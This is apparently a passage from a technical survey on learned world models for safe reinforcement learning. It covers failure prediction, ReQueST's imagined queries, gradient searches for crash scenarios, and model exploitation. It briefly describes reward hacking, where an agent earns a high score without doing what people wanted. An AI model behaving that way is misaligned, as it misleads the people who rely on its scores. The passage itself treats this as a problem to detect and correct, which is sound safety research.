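To see how simulator quality depends on the amount of data, they generated 100,000 runs of random actions and trained 20 more simulators on different amounts of this data. One did not train properly. For the other 19, prediction error fell smoothly with more data, roughly as a *power law*, in which every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about the same factor. A team could use such a curve to estimate from a small sample whether recording more data is worth the money. The curve is less informative about safety because it averages the error over all frames,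 and rare dangerous moments hardly affect the average. It also comes from random actions, so it does not show how many hours of careful driving a new task would need.

In the simulators' images, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long rollouts sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The use of squared error may partly explain these faults. An apple 5 pixels wide covers less than half a percent of the picture, so leaving it out adds little to the error. When the apple could be on the left or the right, drawing a faint apple in both places gives the smallest squared error. More data helped, but even the simulator trained on 100,000 runs showed these faults to some extent, and the researchers suspected that the network's design was the main limit.

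### Turning a video generator into a simulator

In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) turn a text-to-video *diffusion model* into a driving simulator. Such a model learns to remove random noise added to real videos. It can then generate a new video by starting from noise and removing the noise step by step.

The researchers kept the first nine frames free of noise, so that the network would continue an existing scene. They also added an input for the positions that the car will pass through over the next four seconds. In simplified form, training minimises this error:

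‖ real future − D(noisy future; past frames, command, planned positions) ‖²

Here D is the network's attempt to restore the future frames, and the command is a short text such as "turn left".

The researchers first trained the network to continue driving scenes, using 4 million video clips that lacked detailed action records. They then trained it to follow planned positions, using 85,000 real clips and 88,000 clips from CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator. In this second stage, they froze the original network and trained only small added parts, at low resolution. Finally, they trained both the original network and the added parts at full resolution.

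Two further changes penalized the network more for getting motion wrong. When a frame has only a little noise, a network can restore it by averaging the frames around it, without learning how anything moves, so the researchers used heavy noise more often. They also added a second error term that compares the change between frames in the generated video with the change in the real video.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach for robot arms in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*. They trained a model on over 31 million sampled trajectories, then briefly on each new robot or scene. Models of this kind produce much sharper video than the apple simulator, but the video can still show the wrong outcome.

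### Why safe recordings were enough for the apple task

The apple simulators had learned from a few real accidents caused by the contractors' mistakes. To find out whether this mattered, Rahtz and colleagues threw out every recording that contained an accident, then trained new simulators, asked people to judge new simulated runs and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as the original ones, both at the cliff edge and among the blocks.

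The agent could learn to avoid falling even though the new simulators had no recording of a fall to learn from. The contractors had explored the edges carefully, so the recordings contained views from close by, and the simulators could show the agent approaching an edge. The judges had instructions to give the lowest possible score as soon as the agent got too close, whether or not it went over. The agent could therefore learn to turn back before it reached the part that no recording covered.

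The agent's safety depended on those warnings. The judges also had instructions to give a neutral score to any video too blurry to follow, so a simulated fall that became a blur would have counted as neutral if the approach had not already earned the lowest score.

The experiment therefore shows that safe data can be enough to recognise when danger is near. Some tasks also require predicting what happens once the robot is in danger, which is harder. Suppose people mark everything within 30 centimetres of the platform's edge as unsafe. If the charger is in the middle, the robot needs good predictions only up to that line. If the charger is 10 centimetres from the edge, the robot has to cross the line and predict which pushes would send it over the edge, but safe recordings contain no examples of such pushes.

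Some dangers also come without visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Until the robot drops it, the cup is in the gripper, just as in every safe recording, so judges have no nearly unsafe pictures to mark. A simulator trained only on successful deliveries has no example of the gripper opening in mid-air, so it might show the cup staying in the robot's hand.

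The robot may still be safe if people reward it for carrying the cup with the gripper closed and it never tries anything else. Rahtz and colleagues say this is possible but won't always work. In their task, the red blocks were on the way to the apples, so the agent had to learn to steer around them.

### When simulators show failures as successes

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a problem very close to the porcelain-cup problem. They changed successful robot actions in ways that should cause failure, such as releasing an object too early or gripping it too weakly, but kept the starting picture the same. They then checked whether each model showed the failure or wrongly showed a success. They call wrongly showing a success *optimism bias* and attribute it to training data that consists mostly of successful demonstrations.

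After extra training on successful runs of a humanoid robot, the smaller of two versions of the DreamDojo model completed 92% of ordinary tasks in its videos, up from 14%, but its score for showing failures correctly fell from 48.7 to 23.1 out of 100. The larger version also got much better at ordinary tasks, but it scored only 12.8 on failures both before and after the extra training. The evidence that training on successes makes a model worse at showing failures comes mainly from the smaller version, and the larger version's low score shows that size does not fix the problem. Software scored the videos and agreed with human experts a little over 85% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

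Learned simulators are also poor at showing where a policy starts to fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same policies in seven learned simulators and in hand-built ones, which served as the reference. In one test, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero in the hand-built simulator. Only two of the seven learned simulators showed a drop, of just 20 percentage points each, and four showed an improvement. Across 420 comparisons of this kind, the learned simulators underestimated the change in success rate 95% of the time. An engineer who relied on them would overestimate the range of conditions in which the policy works.

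### Practising failure where it is cheap

For the porcelain cup, Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording a robot as it drops plastic cups. They did not test this, but it fits the division of work in which the simulator predicts what happens and people judge it. Plastic and porcelain cups fall from an open gripper in much the same way, so the simulator can learn about the fall from plastic cups. People watching the simulated fall can then judge that porcelain would break.

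*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that low-stakes failures improve a simulator. A robot arm played with toys, blocks and a towel for up to eight hours at a time without supervision. One AI model proposed a task based on the scene, and another tried to carry it out. Deliberately varied wording in the proposals made the robot behave less predictably and led to more missed grasps, slips and collisions.

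The researchers then compared simulators trained on six hours of this play with simulators trained on six hours of human demonstrations. They measured the visual difference between predicted and real videos, where lower is better:

| What happened in the real video | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
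| Slip | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With equal hours of data, play made little difference to predictions of success but clearly improved predictions of failure. The most common error in simulators trained on human data was showing a success that had not happened. More play usually helped, but not with collisions. Collision predictions improved, to 0.072, only when the researchers changed the order of training so that common movements came first and rare events later.

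Yin and colleagues also found that predictions for unfamiliar objects improved as they added more kinds of objects to the training data. This is some evidence that a simulator trained on plastic cups can make accurate predictions about porcelain ones. However, the robot's safety filter limited its joint movements and kept objects within reach, so the recordings leave out whatever the filter prevented. *PlayPolicy* (2026) reports that predictions for dexterous manipulation also improved steadily as autonomous play grew from half an hour to five hours.

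There is no harmless way to crash a car on a real road, so researchers crash cars in hand-built simulators. *ReSim* used clips from one such simulator, CARLA, where one program drove well and another picked its steering and speed at random from preset lists. Earlier models had learned only from careful drivers, and when given a path that left the road, they tended to show the car staying on the road. The model trained with CARLA clips showed the car leaving the road, even in real scenes.

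Yang, Chitta and colleagues also measured how far the simulated car strayed from its planned path in ordinary driving. The error was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. Real videos score 0.58 because the measurement is imperfect, so the clips removed about half of the avoidable error. For dangerous driving, the researchers asked people to compare videos, and most preferred the new model for both realism and following the path. But viewers can't tell from a video whether a real crash would unfold that way. A network trained on CARLA's crashes will learn any mistakes the programmers made in the simulator's crash physics.

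Later papers have taken the same approach. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) combines 9.7 hours of CARLA clips, chosen from about 31 hours of simulated driving, with 4.6 hours of real driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) adds dangerous scenes from hand-built simulators and from a video generator, which varied the weather, hazards and events in 10,000 driving clips. The generated scenes are riskier, because a generator trained on few crashes may depict them wrongly, and the learned simulator may then learn those errors.

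Robotics researchers also use hand-built simulators in this way. *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures so that the model is less likely to predict a successful lift after a missed grasp. *WorldGuide* (2026) produces gross mistakes, such as knocked-over objects, by adding noise to a simulated robot's controls. It collects near misses from policies saved partway through training, which fail at critical moments by, for example, letting go too early. These near misses are especially useful because they show how small the difference between success and failure can be. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) presents videos in which a model trained first in a hand-built simulator responds correctly to movements missing from its later training data, but these are selected examples and not a measured success rate.

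### Accident records, random exploration and internet video

Using recordings of accidents that would have happened anyway causes no further harm. Reddy and colleagues suggested training on examples of past failures but did not try it. Rahtz and colleagues similarly proposed recording people at tasks they already do, so that collecting data causes no additional accidents. However, enough useful records are hard to find. Even very large driving collections contain few collisions, which is why the driving projects above had to simulate them. Crash videos from the internet also usually lack a record of the steering and braking, so a network can learn from them what a crash looks like but not which actions lead to one.

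Random exploration does record the actions, and it reaches dangerous states without anyone planning them. Reusing one simulator for many tasks, as Reddy and colleagues proposed, spreads the harm from exploration across those tasks. If exploration causes 50 falls and the simulator then trains agents for 100 tasks, the average is half a fall per task. That may be acceptable for a small robot with a padded floor. Reuse doesn't help when a single accident would be unacceptable, because all 50 falls happen before the simulator trains any agents. The calculation also assumes that the environment keeps working the same way. If someone fits the robot with different wheels, the old recordings may no longer apply, and exploration may have to start again.

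Pretraining on large video collections requires no new accidents, and it is the basis of Waymo's simulated tornadoes. A general video generator has probably been trained on many clips of objects falling and breaking. In *MiraBench*, some general generators showed failures more reliably than the robot models, with Wan 2.1 scoring 87.2 out of 100. But the comparison was uneven, because the general generators received a written description of the failure, while most of the robot models had to predict it from motor commands. The high score shows that a generator can depict a dropped cup when the text calls for one, but safe training needs a model that shows the cup falling because the gripper opened.

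A model may also be able to generate a failure but rarely do so. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards a failure described in text without changing the starting frames or actions. Steering revealed plausible failures that ordinary generation often missed. A few ordinary rollouts without an accident are therefore weak evidence that an action is safe, even when the model has learned what the accident looks like.

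## Searching the model for dangerous situations with gradients

Even a simulator that can depict an accident may need thousands of random rollouts to produce one, because most action sequences are harmless. A gradient search is usually much faster. It starts with one harmless rollout, calculates how each action affects a danger score, and changes all the actions at once to raise that score. ReQueST, developed by Reddy and colleagues, uses this kind of search to choose the imagined behaviour that people judge. Driving researchers use gradient search to find traffic situations in which a self-driving car crashes.

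### Reaching the edge in two updates

Suppose the platform robot moves along a line. It starts at position 0, the edge is at 5, and it takes ten actions. Each action is a number between −1 and 1 that adds to the robot's position, so the robot falls if the ten actions add up to more than 5.

If the actions are random, with every value equally likely, the forward and backward moves mostly cancel out. The robot passes the edge in only about one rollout in 400, so a person judging random clips would watch hundreds of harmless ones for every fall. Falls quickly become rarer as the task gets longer. With 20 actions and the edge at 10, the robot needs the same average push as before, but random actions take it over the edge only about once in 33,000 rollouts.

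A gradient search needs a score that changes gradually. A score of 1 for a fall and 0 for anything else gives no direction, because a small change to a harmless rollout leaves the score at 0. The logistic function solves this problem:

h = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 5))

Here x is the robot's final position. The hazard score h is close to 0 far from the edge, exactly 0.5 at the edge and close to 1 well beyond it. The search increases log h, whose slope with respect to x is 1 − h. Each action adds directly to x, so every action has that same slope. With a step size of 0.3, each update adds 0.3 times the slope to every action:

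| Updates made | Each action | Final position | Hazard score | Slope of log h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.298 | 2.98 | 0.117 | 0.883 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 5.63 | 0.652 | 0.348 |

Without the logarithm, the first update would have moved the robot by 0.02 instead of 2.98, because the slope of h itself is less than 0.007 at the start. In the longer version, with 20 actions and the edge at 10, the search on log h still needs only two updates. Each update takes one rollout and one backward pass, which together require about as much computing as a few rollouts.

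A real search is harder than this example, because here the score's gradient points towards the edge from the start. A reward model that has never learned about the edge may give the same score on both sides of it, and then its gradient doesn't help the search find the edge.

Dangers can also require several unlikely things to happen together. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tractor and trailer that must reach one spot with both parts at the right angle, which the test counts as the "failure" to find. If one steering sequence in 100 comes near the spot, and one in 100 of those gets the angles right, random search succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

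### The gradient and the ReQueST objective

In a learned simulator, the final state is not a simple sum of the actions. Let the simulator f compute each new state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and let R(s) be the reward model's score for a state. If J is the sum of the scores over a rollout of T steps, the chain rule gives the effect of one action aₖ:

∂J/∂aₖ = Σ ∂R/∂sₜ · ∂sₜ/∂sₜ₋₁ · … · ∂sₖ₊₂/∂sₖ₊₁ · ∂sₖ₊₁/∂aₖ

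The sum runs over every step from t = k + 1 to T. Reading from the right, the product contains the action's effect on the next state, the effect of each state on the one after it, and the effect of state t on the score. In the example with the line, all the simulator's factors are 1. In a neural network, each state is a list of numbers and each factor is a matrix, but standard software calculates the product automatically. Over a long rollout, the product can become extremely large or small, which makes some gradients unreliable.

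A search that only maximises a score may produce something that could never happen. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is now an *acquisition function*, a formula that scores how useful it would be to have a person label the trajectory. The second term, p(τ), is the probability that the model gives the trajectory, and λ sets how much that probability counts. Reddy and colleagues calculate it, up to a constant, as

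p(τ) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The formula penalises unlikely starting states and movements that are unlikely given the actions, such as a sudden jump across the platform. Uncommon actions add no penalty in themselves, so the search can include driving at full speed towards the edge, provided that each resulting movement is likely under the model. This is useful for safety work because people rarely take dangerous actions in careful recordings, and a penalty on unusual actions would steer the search away from dangerous situations.

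Khandait and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from sampling theory. They multiply the model's probability for each trajectory by e^(βS), where S is a failure score. The most probable trajectory after this reweighting is the one that maximises S + (1/β) log p, so 1/β plays the same role as λ. They prove that the reweighting makes failures more frequent if failures tend to score higher than other trajectories. They also warn that a large β may magnify the model's errors along with the failure rate.

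### Four kinds of query

Ideally, J would measure how much better the finished agent would perform after learning from the person's answer. Nobody can calculate this for a realistic task, because that would require finding the best policy for every possible answer. Reddy and colleagues instead used four simpler acquisition functions. Each produces its own *queries*, the imagined trajectories that people judge. The examples in the table come from Car Racing, a video game in which a car should stay on the road.

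| Acquisition function | What the search maximises | What a query can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Disagreement among several reward models | Situations where a label would settle the disagreement | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down. |
| High reward | The predicted reward | Bad or pointless behaviour with a wrongly high score | The car follows the road round a bend. |
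| Low reward | The negative of the predicted reward | Unsafe states that ordinary driving rarely reaches | The car leaves the road as fast as it can. |
| Novelty | Distance from the trajectories already judged | Gaps in the labelled data, whatever their predicted reward | The car stands still. |

To measure uncertainty, Reddy and colleagues trained four networks on the same labels from different random starting points. Each network estimates the probabilities that a step is good, neutral or unsafe. The acquisition function uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each network's estimate is from the average estimate, then averages the four results.

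For example, suppose there are two networks and two classes, safe and unsafe. If both networks give a 50% chance of "unsafe", the divergence is 0. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the divergence is 0.37. Situations where the networks disagree therefore score higher in the search than situations where they all give a probability near 50%.

High-reward queries can expose *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what people wanted. A person can then correct the score before any real agent exploits it. Low-reward queries often confirm a danger the reward model has already partly learned, but they also add examples of unsafe states, which are otherwise scarce. Novelty queries help most at the beginning, when the networks have been trained on too few labels for their disagreement to be very informative.

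In each round, ReQueST generates one trajectory for each acquisition function. The person labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe, and all four networks then train on the enlarged set of labels. Each label has a fixed value, and the predicted reward is the average of these values weighted by the predicted probability of each label. In the navigation task, the values were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so a step with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe had a predicted reward of −1.2.

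The queries also let the person inspect the reward model before anyone deploys an agent. The person can stop once the high-reward clips look good, the low-reward clips look bad and the uncertain ones are truly hard to judge.

### Changing the states as well as the actions

The search on the line changed only the ten actions, and the simulator calculated the positions. Engineers call this *shooting*. In *collocation*, the search can change the states too. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) describes a version of collocation for learned simulators, in which the search adjusts actions and compressed states together, with the model's predictions as constraints.

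The weight λ controls how strictly the states must follow from the actions. Suppose the model on the line predicts each new position with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Apart from a constant, log p then loses half the square of any movement that the action doesn't explain. There are several ways to get the robot from 0 to 6:

- One jump of 6, with no push, loses 18.
- Ten moves of 0.6, with no pushes, lose 1.8.
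- Ten moves of 0.6, each with a push of 0.6, lose nothing.

The search favours none of these when λ = 0, and increasingly favours the last one as λ grows. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for shooting, where every state has to follow from the model.

If the search can choose states freely, it can include places that the robot could not easily reach from its usual start. A person can say that lying at the foot of the platform is bad without seeing how the robot got there, and the reward model can learn from that label even if the trajectory was impossible. This fails if the person can't make sense of the imagined state. An impossible trajectory also doesn't help an engineer who wants to know what the robot might do.

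Changing the states can also mislead the optimiser. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) found that a tiny change to the numbers describing a state could make a network predict that doing nothing would reach a distant goal. In Push-T, a block-pushing task, an existing collocation method succeeded in 15% of 40-step trials, compared with 51% for a gradient search over actions alone.

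Psenka and colleagues' own method treats the states as free variables but ignores the gradients that pass through the network's state input. It succeeded in 59% of the 40-step trials and 10.4% of the 80-step trials. At 80 steps, optimizing actions alone succeeded in 6.4% of trials, and the older collocation method succeeded in none. They measured success inside the learned model and searched for goals, not hazards, so these figures measure how well each method searches, not how many real dangers it would find.

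### The experiments of 2019

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, using programs in place of human judges. The programs labeled consistently, which real people would not always do. Each experiment used only three random seeds.

One task used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. During training, the environment supplied only the digits 5 to 9, but the final test used 0 to 4. ReQueST generated images of digits to be labeled, and its classifier did much better in the test than one trained on labels for the supplied digits. The design made this outcome very likely, because the network that generated the images had trained on all ten digits, so ReQueST could get labels for digits that the baseline never received.

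In the navigation task, the square map with a trap, the baselines' agents failed 75% of the time and ReQueST's agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models learned from labelled real runs that started near the goal, in the corner opposite the final test's starting point. Some of these runs used random actions and others used actions that maximised the current predicted reward. The baselines' reward models detected none of the unsafe states, while ReQueST's detected all of them. However, charts published by Leike and Reddy show ReQueST's agent reaching the goal in only about 60 to 80% of tests, so it sometimes stayed safe without finishing the task.

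This task also shows how a high-reward query can correct a mistake in the reward model. The first labels came from demonstrations in which the agent moved up and to the right, through neutral states, to the goal. The reward model extended this pattern and predicted high rewards in the far corner, well past the goal. ReQueST then generated a query in that corner, and the program labelled it neutral. After a few more queries, the high-reward queries fell inside the goal, the low-reward ones inside the trap, and the uncertain ones around the borders of both.

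The perfect safety record is weak evidence for searching through a simulator, because this task hardly required it. Reddy and colleagues wrote the motion formula by hand, set λ to 0 and made each query one step long. The search could therefore place the agent anywhere on the map and query whether that position was bad, without having to find a series of actions that led into the trap.

Car Racing is a better test. Reddy and colleagues trained a simulator on images from the game, using the approach of Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models*, and searched through imagined 50-step drives. The program labelled new road as good, road the car had already visited as neutral, and anything off the road as unsafe. In Leike and Reddy's chart, the finished agent's reward peaks near 1,700, while the baselines stay below 1,000. The baselines used labels for real drives, which were too similar to each other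 and rarely left the road.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether ReQueST's gradient search contributed to its better results, or whether getting labels on imagined behaviour was enough. For comparison, they asked for labels on random trajectories drawn from the same model. The search helped most in Car Racing, the only task that used long rollouts in a learned simulator, where it led to a much better agent. On MNIST and in navigation, the optimised queries mainly reduced the number of labels needed.

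The researchers also removed one acquisition function at a time. In Car Racing, performance fell most without the low-reward queries, which had supplied the rare examples of leaving the road. In navigation, only removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance. Removing them also hurt on MNIST. Novelty queries helped early on in MNIST but later wasted labels, because they kept producing similar-looking digits. A team starting a new task would have little basis for dropping any of the four.

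The best λ also differed between tasks. An intermediate value worked best on MNIST, and λ = 0 worked best in navigation, which the researchers had designed so that λ = ∞ should fail. In Car Racing, a search that could change the states freely produced clips that were hard to understand, even with a high λ. Reddy and colleagues therefore started each clip from a real frame and let the search choose only how to mix the five possible outcomes that the network predicted for each step. Even then, λ = ∞ gave the best results, with queries that followed the model's ordinary predictions.

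ReQueST's advantage on MNIST and in navigation depended on the change between training and testing. When Reddy and colleagues tested in the training environment, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse, since real trajectories already covered what the agent needed. ReQueST still outperformed the baselines in Car Racing, which had no such change. Imagined queries are therefore most useful when real runs miss something important, either because the agent will start somewhere new or because the runs rarely reach unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues later used gradients to make 200 of the clips that their human judges scored.

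### Hand-built simulators with gradients

A hand-built simulator can also provide gradients for this kind of search if its formulas are smooth. *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025) uses a driving simulator that gives the gradient of the next state with respect to the car's action. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses such gradients to avoid danger rather than find it, by simulating several futures and adjusting the car's next action to improve them. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) combines hand-written physics for a small drone with a learned correction and computes gradients through both.

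The whole simulator doesn't have to be differentiable. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) searched for crashes in the driving simulator CARLA by changing how the surrounding cars steer and accelerate. It calculated the gradients with the *kinematic bicycle model*, a short set of equations that treats a car as a bicycle and predicts its position, direction and speed. The search favoured moving the nearest car closer to the car under test, and penalised surrounding cars that left the road or hit each other.

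A surrounding car's action moves that car and changes how the tested car's driving policy responds. KING calculates gradients only through the first effect, though the tested car still reacts during each simulation. Including both effects took longer per update and found crashes in fewer scenarios within the same time, 75.8% instead of 82.5%. Leaving out the second effect also allowed Hanselmann and colleagues to attack a policy that uses CARLA's camera and laser images, which don't provide gradients. That policy crashed in at least 80% of scenarios with four surrounding cars.

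With three minutes of computing per route, the best method without gradients found crashes in 68.3% of scenarios, and random search found them in 66.7%. The lead of gradient search over these methods is much smaller than in the example with the line, probably because the researchers chose surrounding cars whose routes already passed close to the tested car, so many random changes could cause a collision.

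A rule-based expert driver could find no escape in about 20% of the scenarios with four surrounding cars. It could escape the rest, but Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that not all of those would occur often in daily traffic. The bicycle model prevents cars from sliding sideways, but it does not represent how people usually drive.

A learned model can guide the search even when a hand-built simulator provides no gradients. Khandait and colleagues train a generative model on examples of inputs and outcomes, use its gradients to propose an input that might cause a failure, and then run that input in the original simulator. If the learned model was wrong, they have wasted only one run. Any failure they report has occurred in the hand-built simulator, though it may not occur in reality.

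Having gradients doesn't guarantee a good search. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) note that this kind of planning had performed worse than other methods in learned models. After they changed how the models were trained, gradient-based planning matched or beat a standard sampling method in a tenth of the time.

### Learned traffic and plausible crashes

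A learned traffic model adds information about how people drive. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) trained a network on recorded traffic so that a short list of numbers for each vehicle determines where it goes next. Their method, STRIVE, changes these numbers to cause a crash and penalises values to which the network assigns low probability. This penalty serves the same purpose as the λ log p(τ) term in ReQueST. The network's output passes through the bicycle model, so STRIVE combines learned driving behaviour with a hand-built model of motion.

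The training data contained no collisions, so a strong penalty for unrealistic behavior made it hard for any vehicle to crash into the tested car. Rempe and colleagues therefore relaxed the penalty for whichever vehicle was closest to crashing and kept the other traffic close to normal. As a result, the vehicle most likely to hit the tested car is also the least constrained to behave realistically.

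With a rule-based driving planner, the crash rate rose from 1.2% in the original scenes to 27.4% in the changed ones, and a second search found an escape in 86.8% of the crashes. This doesn't make STRIVE worse than KING at finding crashes, because the two studies attacked different planners in different scenes. Rempe and colleagues made a fairer comparison by building a version that used written kinematics without the traffic model. They tested both on a car that simply repeated its recorded route, and compared the scenes where both caused a crash:

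| Measure | Written kinematics only | Learned traffic model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking car's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacking car hit an area outside the road | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance from the most similar recorded route | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Crashes with an escape | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The version with the learned model did better on every measure. The version without it controlled only one car, chosen in advance, which may explain part of the difference. Still, both versions could calculate gradients, so the comparison suggests that the main benefit of learned traffic is that it makes the dangers more believable.

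Some newer methods keep the learned traffic model but drop the gradient search. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts by choosing where and how two cars collide, then uses a network to predict the attacking car's movements backwards in time. It produced a collision in all 500 scenes tested from Waymo's data, compared with 53.4% for STRIVE. It took about one second per scene instead of 9.5, and it produced several different crashes from the same scene, while STRIVE repeatedly produced nearly the same one.

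The perfect score comes largely from the method's design, which starts with the collision and has the tested car follow its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake. The crashes were slightly less realistic by most of the measures Liu and colleagues report. The attacking car hit other traffic in 39.1% of cases, against 35.8% for STRIVE, and its speeds matched real traffic a little less closely. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) also builds its scenarios from a chosen moment of collision.

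Researchers don't agree on what makes a crash plausible. *Collision Snapshot* counts how often the attacking car crosses the road boundary, much as Rempe and colleagues did. *RCG* (2025), which bases its attacking cars on real crashes, does not penalise leaving the road, because cars in real crashes often do so. It produced more near misses and glancing impacts, whereas methods that directly maximised danger produced more extreme scenes. *SaFeR* (2026) limits the attacking car to movements that are likely under a traffic model and leave the tested car a way to avoid the crash.

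Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, used gradients to attack two planners that drive from camera images. Generating realistic video for a single scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and a search needs about 60 attempts, so they kept video out of the search. They copied the part of each planner that chooses the route and trained a small network to feed it the positions of cars and lanes instead of pictures. Gradients then passed through this learned copy, which stood in for the driver, and through a hand-built bicycle model of vehicle motion.

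To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, the researchers sorted attacks by angle and timing and kept the closest approach in each category. They rejected 15% of the attacks because the tested car could not have stayed 4 metres clear after a one-second reaction delay. They then made videos of 50 remaining scenes for each planner. One real planner crashed into the attacking car in 32 of its 50 scenes and the other in 26, so attacks on the copy often worked on the original too.

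The attacks also reflected weaknesses specific to the planner being attacked. When one planner was trained further on the 50 scenes from attacks on it, mixed with normal driving, its collision rate in a different simulator fell by 18.3 percentage points, from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training it on the other planner's scenes reduced the rate by only 6.7 points.

Seyam and colleagues give less evidence that the scenes resemble real traffic. They limited the attacking car's steering and acceleration and kept it on the road, but did not measure how often people drive that way. Every scene has one attacking car and no attacking pedestrians or cyclists. On ordinary recorded scenes, the copies missed 43% and 46% of the collisions that the real planners' routes would have caused. A search that finds no crashes is therefore only weak evidence that a planner is safe.

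## When the gradients mislead and what to use instead

A gradient search can fail even when the software calculates every gradient correctly. The model may be inaccurate in the situations the search reaches, the rollout may be so long that the gradient becomes enormous or almost disappears, or a collision may change the motion so abruptly that the gradient does not reflect the change. Each problem has its own symptoms. The usual alternative is to try many random variations and compare the results, which helps with all three problems to some extent but requires more computation.

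### Errors in the model

*Model exploitation* happens when an optimiser finds behaviour that succeeds only because the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

Suppose a learned simulator overestimates the grip of the platform robot's wheels. Policy A drives close to the edge, reaches the charger quickly and scores 0.95 on average in the model. Policy B stays further from the edge and scores 0.90. On the real platform, A slides off in one run out of five. If a fall has a reward of −10, A's real average is 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.24, but an optimiser that uses only the model still picks A.

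The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable in large sets of policies. If a small change to a policy raises its score in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. When the set contains every small variation on a policy, such a change exists unless the model ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same score. The theorem doesn't establish how much real performance a reversal loses or whether an optimiser will find it. For a weaker definition that allows a tolerance ε, the paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot occur.

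In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), researchers trained a planner inside a learned simulator to move cubes with a robot arm. In the simulator, a cube sometimes stuck to the arm even though the gripper had missed it, an error that better search could not have fixed. The researchers ran the planner in the environment, trained the simulator further on the recorded failures, and then retrained the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one simulator and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another, but they could not say when the problem would come back. The repair also requires real failures, which is acceptable for a missed cube but not for a fall from the platform.

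### Why sampling suffered less from these errors

Agrawal and colleagues measured exploitation directly. Their planners looked for actions that would bring a simulated robot or object to a goal, and the loss was the squared distance between the final state and the goal. They calculated this loss twice, once from the model's prediction and once by running the same actions in the true environment:

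gap = loss in the environment − loss in the model

A large positive gap means the plan works much better in the model than in reality. On 50 unseen maze tasks, gradient search steadily reduced the loss in the model but not the real loss, so the gap kept growing. This growing gap is the main symptom of model exploitation, and engineers can see it only if they run some of the plans outside the model.

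The *cross-entropy method*, a standard search without gradients, had almost no gap. In these experiments it drew 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, ran each in the model and kept the best 30. It then set the distribution's average and spread to match those 30 and drew again. After 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts, it used the average as the plan. Gradient search instead adjusted one sequence 100 times.

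Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Gradient search can move into states unlike any in the training data, where the model's errors are large. The model's loss may also contain many false low points, because nobody trained the model to have sensible gradients. A random sample is unlikely to land in a narrow false low point, and averaging 30 sequences reduces the influence of any one that does. This probably explains much of the method's advantage.

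They tried two changes to the model's training, one for each suspected cause. In *online world modelling*, they planned with gradients, ran the planned actions in the true simulator and trained the model on the results. In *adversarial world modelling*, they took recorded steps and shifted the state and action slightly in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error. They then trained the model to predict the original outcome from the shifted state and action. The second method needs no simulator and only doubles the number of backward passes.

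The table shows the percentage of tasks each planner completed, out of 50 per entry:

| Task | Gradients, original model | Gradients, online training | Gradients, adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Two rooms joined by a door | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

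With adversarial training, gradient search also matched the cross-entropy method at arranging a rope, and nearly matched it at arranging a pile of particles. The six-point lead in the maze is only three extra successes in 50 trials, but the improvement over the original model is large in every row. In the block-pushing task, gradient search took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes per plan on one graphics processor, while the cross-entropy method took from a few minutes to over half an hour.

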